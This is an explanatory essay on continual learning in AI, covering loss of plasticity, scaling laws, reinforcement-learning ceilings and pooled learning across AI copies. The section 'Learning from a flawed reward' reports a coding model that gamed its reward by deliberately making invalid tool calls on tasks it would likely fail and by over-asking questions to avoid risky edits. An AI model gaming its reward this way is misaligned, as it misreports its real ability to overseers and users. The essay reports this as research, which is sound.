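A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) demonstrated this with a long series of equally difficult tasks. The researchers took 1,000 categories, with 700 pictures each, from ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Each task was to tell two categories apart, such as cats and houses. A thousand categories make about half a million pairs, so the researchers could continue for as long as they liked. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 200 others. It carried nearly all of its weights over unchanged to the start of the next task.

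On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 percent of the test pictures correctly. With well-chosen settings, accuracy improved at first and then fell. By the 2,000th task, the networks did little or no better than a linear network, which weighs the pixels directly, without intermediate layers for recognising shapes. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported a fall from 89 to 77 percent, doubling the error rate. An untrained network would have learned the 2,000th task better than one already trained on the previous 1,999.

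Dohare and colleagues found the same problem in two other settings. In the first, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100, with the old pictures still available. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

The second was a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk by reinforcement learning. When the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, a standard algorithm relearned less well each time. Even when the friction stayed constant, performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps the robot failed on every attempt. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had found a similar decline in agents that cycled through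 Atari games.

Part of the explanation is that many of the network's units end up outputting zero for every picture. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, and in a common design it outputs zero if the total is negative. Training changes a unit according to how its output affects the error. A unit that always outputs zero has no effect on the error, so training can't make it useful again. Other units become so similar that they add little, and the weights tend to grow. A new network has small random weights, so its units respond to many different things, but long training gradually reduces that variety.

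The remedy that worked best, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing idle units with new ones. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight. The new algorithm also keeps a running score of how useful each unit is:

*u* ← 0.99*u* + 0.01 × |*h*| × Σ|*w*|.

Here *h* is the unit's output and Σ|*w*| is the total size of its outgoing weights, so a unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or if other units barely use it. At long intervals, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score in a layer and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. Those zero weights also give the new unit the lowest score, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a while. In the test with 100 kinds of object, the algorithm replaced about one unit in a 512-unit layer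 every 200 updates.

With this change, the network kept learning well throughout 5,000 ImageNet tasks. It lost no plasticity on the 100 kinds of object, and the robot was still improving on a floor with constant friction when the experiment ended. Simpler methods that keep the weights small also helped, and one of them was still improving after 5,000 tasks. Several popular training techniques made the problem worse.

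Dohare and colleagues describe the remedy as working "apparently indefinitely", which is the most any experiment could show. Their ImageNet test didn't check whether the network could still do earlier tasks. Like the pigeons that learned their last sets of pictures as quickly as their first, a network can keep its ability to learn while forgetting what it learned earlier. Loss of plasticity seems to be a learner ceiling that engineers can remove, but removing it doesn't make knowledge accumulate.

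### Do language models lose plasticity too?

The networks in those experiments were small, and their tasks changed abruptly. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks keep their ability to learn longer when tasks change gradually, as they often do outside a laboratory. For tasks that change abruptly, it suggests mixing the old task with the new one during the transition.

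Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on five billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never learned Vietnamese.

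Learning other languages at first made most of the models better at learning Vietnamese, but every model eventually got worse at it. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million weights began after the seventh. The effect was small enough that differences between the languages often hid it. For a model with *P* weights, the decline began after about

*T* = 0.000013 × *P*^0.8269

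blocks of five billion tokens. According to this formula, a model ten times larger can train for about 6.7 times as long before it declines. A model with a billion weights would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about 9 trillion. Both predictions fit an earlier study of models of those sizes.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that making a model larger delays the problem but can't prevent it. The delay could be very long, about 540 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion weights according to the formula, although that model would be 3,000 times larger than any they tested. Size may not help with forgetting, since Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

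The decline didn't require abrupt changes, since three small models also got worse when all eight languages were mixed together throughout. Inactive units and growing weights often accompanied the decline, but neither fully explained it. Prakash, He and colleagues proposed a more general cause in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. Training moves a network's weights in directions that reduce its error. They found that when a network fails to learn a new task, most of the directions that would make a real difference have already disappeared by the time the task starts.

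### Learning from a flawed reward

A network that remembers everything and stays able to learn can still learn the wrong thing. Composer sometimes has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded any session with an invalid tool call. When a valid attempt failed, training made similar attempts less likely, but it had no such effect on invalid calls, so the model learned to make them deliberately on tasks it would probably fail. The researchers fixed this by counting an invalid call as a failure.

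A second flaw was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, and the model received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Asking is often sensible, but nothing in the reward stopped the model from asking more and more. When the researchers noticed that the model was making fewer edits, they changed the reward.

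Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. This protection is weaker when users can't tell whether the work is good. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied this problem in 127 simulated "lives" of two weeks to a year. In each life, a small language model attempted 30 tasks a day, such as shopping online for a simulated customer. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those overnight.

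When the model judged its own work, it improved for a while and then got worse. Kongsilp next tried a separate model that read the customers' reactions. One version mistook polite resignation for approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training on those mistakes. A more cautious version learned only from clear verdicts. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to those of a model that saw the true results, but by day 60 it was no better than the self-judging model. Its lessons were still accurate, but there were apparently too few of them.

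In a second set of tasks, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it accepted were failures that the customer had thanked the model for. Across 97 of the two-week shopping lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end worse (a correlation of −0.81).

These models were tiny, with at most 1.7 billion weights, and a larger model would probably judge its own work better. But even a model that is better at interpreting a customer's reactions can't learn from them something the customer doesn't know. Mistakes can also compound, because a model that learned a bad lesson last night produces the attempts it learns from today.

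### The programme for endless learning

David Silver, who led much of Google DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, wants agents to learn from results instead of people's opinions of their work. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that AI is running out of human writing that can still improve it, and that agents will need a source of data that gets better as they do, which could be their own experience. The essay's main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

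Silver and Sutton's agent would learn from a single stream of experience lasting years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation. A health assistant, for example, would follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice. The agent would store what it learned in its policy, which chooses its actions, and in a world model, which predicts their consequences. The world model could help in unfamiliar situations by letting the agent compare plans before trying any of them.

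The agent's rewards would come from measurable results, such as heart rate or exam marks. Silver and Sutton argue that if an expert judges an action before seeing its results, the agent can't discover anything better than the expert recognises. In 2016, commentators were sure one of AlphaGo's moves against the champion Lee Sedol was a mistake, but it was key to winning the game. To keep such an agent useful, users would state a goal, and a second network would choose which measurements count towards it and adjust that choice based on the users' satisfaction. Kongsilp's thankful customers show how that could go wrong. Measurements make the reward less dependent on opinion, but if it ultimately depends on satisfaction, a user who can't see a failure can still reward it.

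*Position* (2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement learning, makes the more limited argument that an agent that can't behave perfectly should keep learning if it still receives a reward after deployment. It argues that switching learning off wastes the information in that reward indefinitely.

Silver and Sutton's essay is a proposal and reports no new experiments. They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement-learning agents excelled in simulations with clear rewards but didn't extend that success to open-ended problems in the real world. AlphaProof also learned in unusually good conditions, since a proof checker can establish immediately and exactly whether a proof is correct. By contrast, someone who follows a health assistant's advice may wait years to learn whether it worked.

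Sutton outlined a design for such an agent in a 2025 talk. He called it OaK, short for "options and knowledge", where an option is a learned way of behaving that the agent can use as a single step in a plan. The agent picks a feature of its experience, such as a light being on, and sets itself the task of bringing it about. It learns an option that does this, learns to predict the option's results, and then uses the option in its plans. New options lead to new experiences, which provide more features to turn into tasks. Animals stop improving once they get the reward because they have no reason to change. OaK would partly address this problem by continuing to give itself new tasks, although some of them might be pointless. It also requires every part of the network to keep learning for life, so it would fail if the network lost plasticity. Sutton, who co-wrote the *Nature* study with Dohare,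 presented OaK as a vision and not as a finished system.

Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to someone familiar with his thinking, its aim is "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge" (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Four of the six "cofounders" came from Google DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players of the video game StarCraft II. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will use Google's data centres and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. These reports show that investors and well-known researchers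 take the idea seriously, but they contain no experimental results showing whether it works.

### When might continual learning be solved?

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn the details and preferences of a job as well as a person can. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". Transformer reports that this made some people wonder whether Anthropic knew something other researchers didn't.

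By early December 2026, Douglas's forecast had come true only in a weak sense. Composer learned from its users within hours, but it needed billions of tokens of feedback on one kind of work, whereas a new employee learns from a few corrections. People also had to find and fix the flaws in its reward. Trajectory was still selling its platform as a fix for models that can't learn from their mistakes without engineers, and Kongsilp's models faded within months. A lab might have an unpublished solution. Amodei's remark is harder to check because he gave no date.

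Kokotajlo gave even odds for the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He thought that once AI could write software better than people, it would speed up research and bring forward discoveries that would otherwise take until 2032. *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, describes developers training their AI further every week, and eventually every day, partly on records of real work. In the scenario, a crude version of this works in early 2027. Cursor's five-hour cycle was already faster in March 2026, although for only one product. Neither date has arrived, but Cursor's experience fits Kokotajlo's expectation that crude solutions would come first.

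Zvi also quotes a reply to Patel from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought that AI training could resemble human learning on the job. Greenblatt saw two differences of degree, which were that AIs are worse at telling whether they have done something well and that they learn less from each attempt. Kongsilp's experiments support the first point, since the models got worse when they chose their own lessons.

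Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that the field needed a new learning algorithm. He called continual learning a "nerd snipe", a problem so interesting that it distracts researchers from more useful work. He argued that if developers kept scaling up existing systems, they would get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Zvi made the weaker claim that AI could transform the world without continual learning.

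Events in 2026 favour Zvi's claim. An AI model settled the exponent of matrix multiplication that autumn, when most AI systems still did most of their learning before release. Lambert's claim is harder to support. The stored lessons in *Learning on the Job* helped Mistral Large a great deal without changing its weights, but the model still failed three-quarters of the time, and a person who failed that often after training would probably lose the job.

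## Do AI systems level off when they are trained for longer?

One of the cleanest records of an AI improving through experience alone comes from the board game Go. In 2017, David Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from the rules and random moves and was trained without human games. It played about 29 million games against itself over 40 days, using the same learning algorithm throughout.

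Silver's team tracked AlphaGo Zero's progress in Elo ratings, a scale on which a player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four. By about the third day, AlphaGo Zero had passed 3,739, the rating of the version that beat Lee Sedol. By about day 21 it had reached 4,858, level with AlphaGo Master, a later version that had beaten top professionals online. It finished at 5,185 after 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against Master. It gained roughly 60 points a day between day 3 and day 21, and about 17 a day from then on. Improvement had slowed, but 40 days of training can't show whether it would eventually have stopped.

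AlphaGo Zero learned by combining a neural network with a search. The network proposed promising moves and estimated who would win. The search used this to explore how the game might continue, and it usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to choose the search's move without searching and to predict the winner more accurately, which also improved the next search. At the end of training, the network without the search had a rating of only 3,055, so it could still have learned a lot from the search.

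Playing against itself also gave the program an evenly matched opponent. The result of an even match carries one bit of information. If one side wins 99 percent of the time, the average result carries only 0.08 bits, because the winner is nearly always predictable. Against a fixed opponent, AlphaGo Zero would soon have won nearly every game and learned little, but an opponent that improved along with it kept exposing its weaknesses.

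Few activities allow this kind of practice. A computer can play out any sequence of Go moves exactly, and the rules determine who has won. Two copies of an AI could practise negotiating with each other, but no rule determines which negotiated well. Practice in language is also hard to start from scratch. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that a language model that began with random output would almost never earn a reward. Developers therefore first train it on human text, a stage called pretraining.

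### What more text can teach

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a document. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One equation fitted their losses well:

*L* = *E* + *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β*.

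Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The best fit had *E* = 1.69, *a* = 406.4, *b* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

The constant *E* is the lowest loss any model could reach, because text is partly unpredictable. Someone who knew that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time would still have an average loss of 0.61 per toss, and no reader can be sure what comes after "My sister's name is". *E* therefore sets a task ceiling, and the term with *N* adds a learner ceiling. According to the equation, a model with 70 billion weights can't get below a loss of about 1.77, however much text it trains on.

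Only the last term shrinks as the model trains on more text, and it follows a power law. Ten times as much text roughly halves the term, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 3,700 times as much. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the 70-billion-weight model has a loss of about 1.94. With 14 trillion the loss is 1.86, and with 140 trillion it is 1.82. The loss keeps falling with more text, but it is already close to its asymptote.

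A limit on loss isn't necessarily a limit on intelligence, though. To predict the last line of a difficult calculation, a model has to do the calculation. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that nobody knows how low the loss can go on the text OpenAI uses to test its models. He expects that as models approach that limit, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. That is plausible but hard to test without knowing where the limit is.

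Loss can level off while a model's abilities keep improving. On a test set of OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, the models learned to reason through hard problems. Zvi concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining. As Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

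The plateau in loss then ended. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, so even if it is real, it doesn't show what an unchanged algorithm would have achieved.

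### Why people need so much less data

Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is at least 50,000 times as much. Similarly, AlphaStar learned StarCraft II by imitating about 18 years' worth of human games and then playing the equivalent of 13,300 years against itself, whereas a person can become competitive in less than a year.

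These figures come from a LessWrong essay, which argues that most such comparisons are unfair because people already know a great deal when they start. It describes a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, who removed familiar visual cues from a simple platform game. Players could no longer recognise ladders, enemies or keys by sight, and they took over twenty minutes to finish instead of under two. Similarly, a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move.

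People learn from their senses as well as from words. The essay estimates that by the age of 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the text used to train a leading model. But Patel and Byrnes, who replied to the essay, point out that blind people are just as intelligent as sighted people. Deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer words than Patel's 200 million, and they are no less capable. The amount of sensory data therefore can't explain much of the gap.

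Evolution is another possible explanation. Patel argues that the human genome, with about three billion letters, is far too small to store the trained weights of a leading model, which take up terabytes. Evolution may instead have supplied a good learning algorithm and useful innate rewards. If so, people do have a better way of learning, though it took a very long time to develop.

The brain is also bigger than any current model. It has around 150 trillion connections, and larger models need less data to reach the same loss. Patel uses the loss equation to show that size can't close the gap. Suppose a developer has split a fixed amount of computing power between model size and data in the best possible way. The computing power needed is proportional to *N* × *D*, so making the model 1 percent larger costs as much as adding 1 percent more data. The larger model reduces the size term by about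 0.34 percent, and the extra data reduces the data term by about 0.28 percent. At the best split these reductions must be equal, or the developer could do better by moving some computing power from one to the other. Therefore

0.34 × (size term) = 0.28 × (data term),

and the size term is 0.82 times the data term.

Now make the model infinitely large, so that the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old value without raising the loss. Because the data term is proportional to 1/*D*^0.28, the model can manage with less data by a factor of

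1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the original fit, and their constants give a factor of about seven.

This result assumes the best split between model size and data. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than that, because a small model is cheaper to run. If such a model's size term were three times its data term, an infinitely large model would need about 140 times less data to match it, which is still far short of 50,000. The equation comes from models much smaller than the brain, and it describes one family of designs trained to predict text. So it supports Patel's claim that making current models bigger won't match human learning, but it doesn't rule out a better algorithm.

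Byrnes suggests a fairer comparison. If prior experience fully explained why people learn to drive so quickly, someone could let a general learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds and watching videos, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. No known algorithm can do this. EfficientZero V2, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after two hours of play per game. It needs less experience because it does much more computation on each piece. The essay gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

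The gap is therefore smaller than the raw token counts suggest, but probably still large. It limits how much a model learns from a given amount of experience, but not how capable the model can eventually become. Patel adds that a company can afford inefficient training because it can spread the cost over billions of uses.

The quality of the experience matters too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each combination of public training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. An AI system can therefore improve much faster with the same learning algorithm if someone chooses better data for it.

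### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts a maths problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) studies how performance grows with this kind of training, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Most of its experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 53,000 maths problems and tested it on 1,000 others.

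The share of test problems it solved, *R*, followed an S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*).

Here *C* is the computing power spent so far, *R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *C*ₘ is the computing power at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 0.2, has a ceiling of 0.6, and reaches the midpoint after 1,000 GPU-hours, with *B* equal to 1. It scores 0.4 after 1,000 GPU-hours, 0.56 after 10,000 and 0.596 after 100,000. This curve has the same form as 100*t*/(*t*+1), the score of the learner that improves every day but never reaches 100.

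Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the model's performance over the next 50,000.

But the ceiling depended on how they trained the model. One program generated the model's attempts and another adjusted its weights, and rounding made them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. When the researchers used more precise numbers in the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A different formula for turning rewards into weight changes also raised it. Letting the model write longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and so did processing more problems at once. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

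These effects don't simply add up. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most reversals changed how quickly the model improved but barely changed its ceiling. With the other improvements in place, even numerical precision made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model.

The ceiling may also partly reflect the practice problems. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, or every attempt fails, the method has no better attempt to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A fixed set of 53,000 problems gets easier as the model improves, whereas AlphaGo Zero's opponent improved whenever AlphaGo Zero did. Some ceiling was also inevitable because *R* is a share of problems solved and can't exceed 1.

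*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether early results can reveal a ceiling. It fitted both the S-shaped curve and a curve without a ceiling, on which each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 training steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, a model that practised only maths stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while one that practised maths and programming began to level off on several tests. A good fit to either curve early in training is therefore weak evidence about the long run.

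Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from practice. Shen and colleagues trained chess models of up to a billion weights on human games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster. For the one model size with enough data to estimate a ceiling, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher ceiling.

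### Does practice add new abilities?

A model might score higher because it has learned something new, or only because it succeeds more often at what it could already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

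Suppose that before reinforcement learning, a model solves one problem 2 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time. Afterwards, it solves the first 60 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 1.5 to 30 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model's average chance of solving a problem at least once would be 96 percent, and the trained model's would be 50 percent.

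Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one maths test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percent ahead with 128 attempts. The researchers also read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. For most of these problems, valid reasoning led to at least one of the correct answers, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. Training a model on a stronger model's reasoning did add new solutions.

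A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their ProRL paper. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, with measures to keep it from settling too early on a few kinds of answer. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, it found solution strategies beyond those of the original model. Perhaps the earlier models had been trained too briefly, or on too narrow a range of problems.

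Experiments in 2026 suggest that both sides were partly right. Cheng and colleagues usually saw the pattern that Yue and colleagues had reported, especially in maths. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, maths practice raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024 attempts. On a set of programming problems, adding programming practice to the maths reversed the effect of training on the success rate with many attempts.

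Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods that the models used on 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 different methods per question, compared with 3.24 for the original model. Yet about 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a method that the original had not used in any of its 16 attempts at the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 of the original's attempts compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's used a faster search. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original could never have found the faster search. Counting solved problems can't settle the dispute either, because Cheng and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, just changing how often a system uses its existing methods can raise or lower the number of problems it solves in many attempts.

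Chess offers a more direct test, because researchers can calculate the probability a model gives each legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves the model already favoured. On harder puzzles, a correct move that started with a probability below 5 percent sometimes rose into the model's top three. Training also made some wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why larger models gained little when they had 16 attempts.

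Some skills may be too rare in the original model for it to discover them through practice. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that a short period of later training does not easily add basic reasoning skills that pretraining left out. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by finding problems at the edge of a model's ability, having a teacher help the model with them, and then using reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. The model's results improved both with one attempt per problem and with 256, but some of its new knowledge came from the teacher.

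The distinction between adding abilities and sharpening existing ones matters less over many rounds of practice. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and a model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success on each step to 90 percent, it will find the solution about 35 percent of the time. The model could already get each step right some of the time, but in practice the complete solution is a new ability. AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case. It became the strongest Go player in the world, but by a strict enough standard it only sharpened what it could already do, since random play could in principle produce a perfect game.

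Human text doesn't limit what a model can learn either, where a computer can check the answers. Pachocki reports that OpenAI began getting groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Some of the results answered questions that he and colleagues with a background in mathematics had long thought about, so the model was probably not repeating solutions from its human text. A proof checker can verify a correct proof even if no person could have found it, so a model can learn from successes that go beyond its human examples. The limit that Silver and Sutton described still applies where people judge the work.

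### Which curves have a ceiling?

According to the loss equation, a language model of fixed size has a ceiling, because more text can't remove the size term. Khatri and colleagues' models also had ceilings. AlphaGo Zero and Cheng and colleagues' maths-only model were improving more slowly by the end of training but hadn't clearly reached a ceiling, although there is a limit to how well Go can be played and the maths test has a maximum score. All these curves hold only if the network stays able to learn, and very long training can weaken that ability.

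Many of the ceilings were far below what the task allowed, and people raised them by making the network larger, letting it write longer answers, choosing better problems or correcting its arithmetic, rather than giving it more practice. The rounding error is an example of a limit that an AI could not have passed simply by continuing to learn. With that error in place, more practice would have taken Khatri and colleagues' model ever closer to 0.52, but it would not have fixed the program that was training the model. An AI that knew enough about its own training could have found the error, but correcting it would have meant changing the learning algorithm.

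## How fast can the world supply what an AI needs to learn?

A person can hold only one or two jobs at a time, and much of what she learns is lost when she retires. Copies of an AI could work in thousands of different jobs at once and combine what they learn in a single model. In June 2025, Patel argued that this pooling would make continual learning far more powerful in AIs than it is in people. With copies learning on the job throughout the economy, one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought it might become a superintelligence quite rapidly, with no further algorithmic progress.

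Patel called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". The AI would improve by working for hospitals, law firms and shops, not by writing better AI software inside an AI company. How fast it improved would therefore depend on how quickly the world supplied new things for it to learn.

### Learning every job at once

Patel described how pooling might work in a later essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, and credited the idea to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents would do jobs and bring what they learned back to a central "hive mind" model, which would train on all of it in batches. Each agent could be a specialist, with a general ability to reason plus the knowledge for one job. Cursor already does something similar for a single product when it retrains Composer on many users' sessions every few hours.

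Pooling what copies of an AI learn would avoid much of the repeated schooling that human culture needs to pass on knowledge. Every new worker has to spend years learning what earlier generations already knew. A new copy of an AI could start with everything the earlier copies had learned, provided the central model had not forgotten it. Patel adds that the copy could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes.

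But many lessons are useful in only one place. Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently, every job includes a hundred such small judgements a day, and building a training programme for each of them would be impractical.

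A copy that learned on the job would not need a special programme, but what it learned from one laboratory's slides might be useless in the next. After working in a hundred laboratories, the pooled model would still have to adapt to the next one, but it would adapt faster because it would have learned how slides tend to vary.

### Diminishing returns to more copies

Patel doubts that a larger workforce would keep learning at the same rate. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal, and the next thousand would learn less. The millionth might see nothing important that the other 999,999 had missed. He suggested that returns might follow a power law in the number of copies. If *E* is the remaining error and *N* is the number of copies, then

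*E* = *aN*^(−*b*),

where *a* is the error of a single copy and *b* sets how much each additional copy helps.

Patel gave no value for *b* and had no data from which to estimate it, so this example uses 0.3. Multiplying the number of copies by 1,000 then divides the error by 1,000^0.3, or about eight. If a single copy gets 40 percent of its cases wrong, a thousand copies that pool their lessons get 5 percent wrong, and a million get 0.6 percent wrong. The first eightfold improvement takes 999 extra copies, and the second takes 999,000. With an exponent of 0.1, each of these steps would only halve the error, and with 0.5 it would divide the error by about 32.

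If the error depends on total experience, then the error of a fixed number of copies follows the same curve over time. With an exponent of 0.3, halving the error takes ten times as much experience. A million copies that had worked for a month would need nine more months to halve their error and another 90 to halve it again. Most of the improvement would come early, and keeping up the pace would require adding ever more copies.

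Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. A thousand human salespeople will try many approaches to win over a difficult customer, while a thousand identical copies may try only a few. Reinforcement learning can make this worse. Cheng and colleagues' trained model used fewer different methods per question than the original. Developers could instruct copies to experiment, but each experiment risks doing a customer's job badly.

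Patel expects companies to release partial solutions to continual learning, which rivals will soon work out and copy. In December 2025 he thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. If a company's AI learned at a tenth of the human rate, its competitors and everyone else would have time to notice. Patel does think a sudden, complete solution would decide the race. The first company to have one could pull away from its rivals because it would have the most copies at work and so learn the most.

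### Three thousand lifetimes of learning

Patel's argument relies on many copies, but Greenblatt pointed out that a single large training run could already contain a great deal of learning. His comment appears below the text of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay in which Patel set out his thesis. Greenblatt estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected AI companies to be doing training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon. Dividing one by the other gives

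10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300.

If an AI could learn as efficiently as a person, using about as much computing power as a brain, one such run would give it more than 3,000 lifetimes of 30 years each, or about 100,000 years of learning. Greenblatt concluded that such an AI would become vastly superhuman almost immediately. He thought even 10²⁶ operations would presumably be enough, which is still about 330 lifetimes, or 10,000 years.

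The estimate for the brain is rough, because nobody knows how many computer operations it takes to match what a brain does in a second. A total of 3 × 10²³ operations over 30 years works out to about 3 × 10¹⁴ a second. If the true figure were ten times higher, the larger run would contain about 330 lifetimes of study and the smaller one about 33, which is still more than any person has had.

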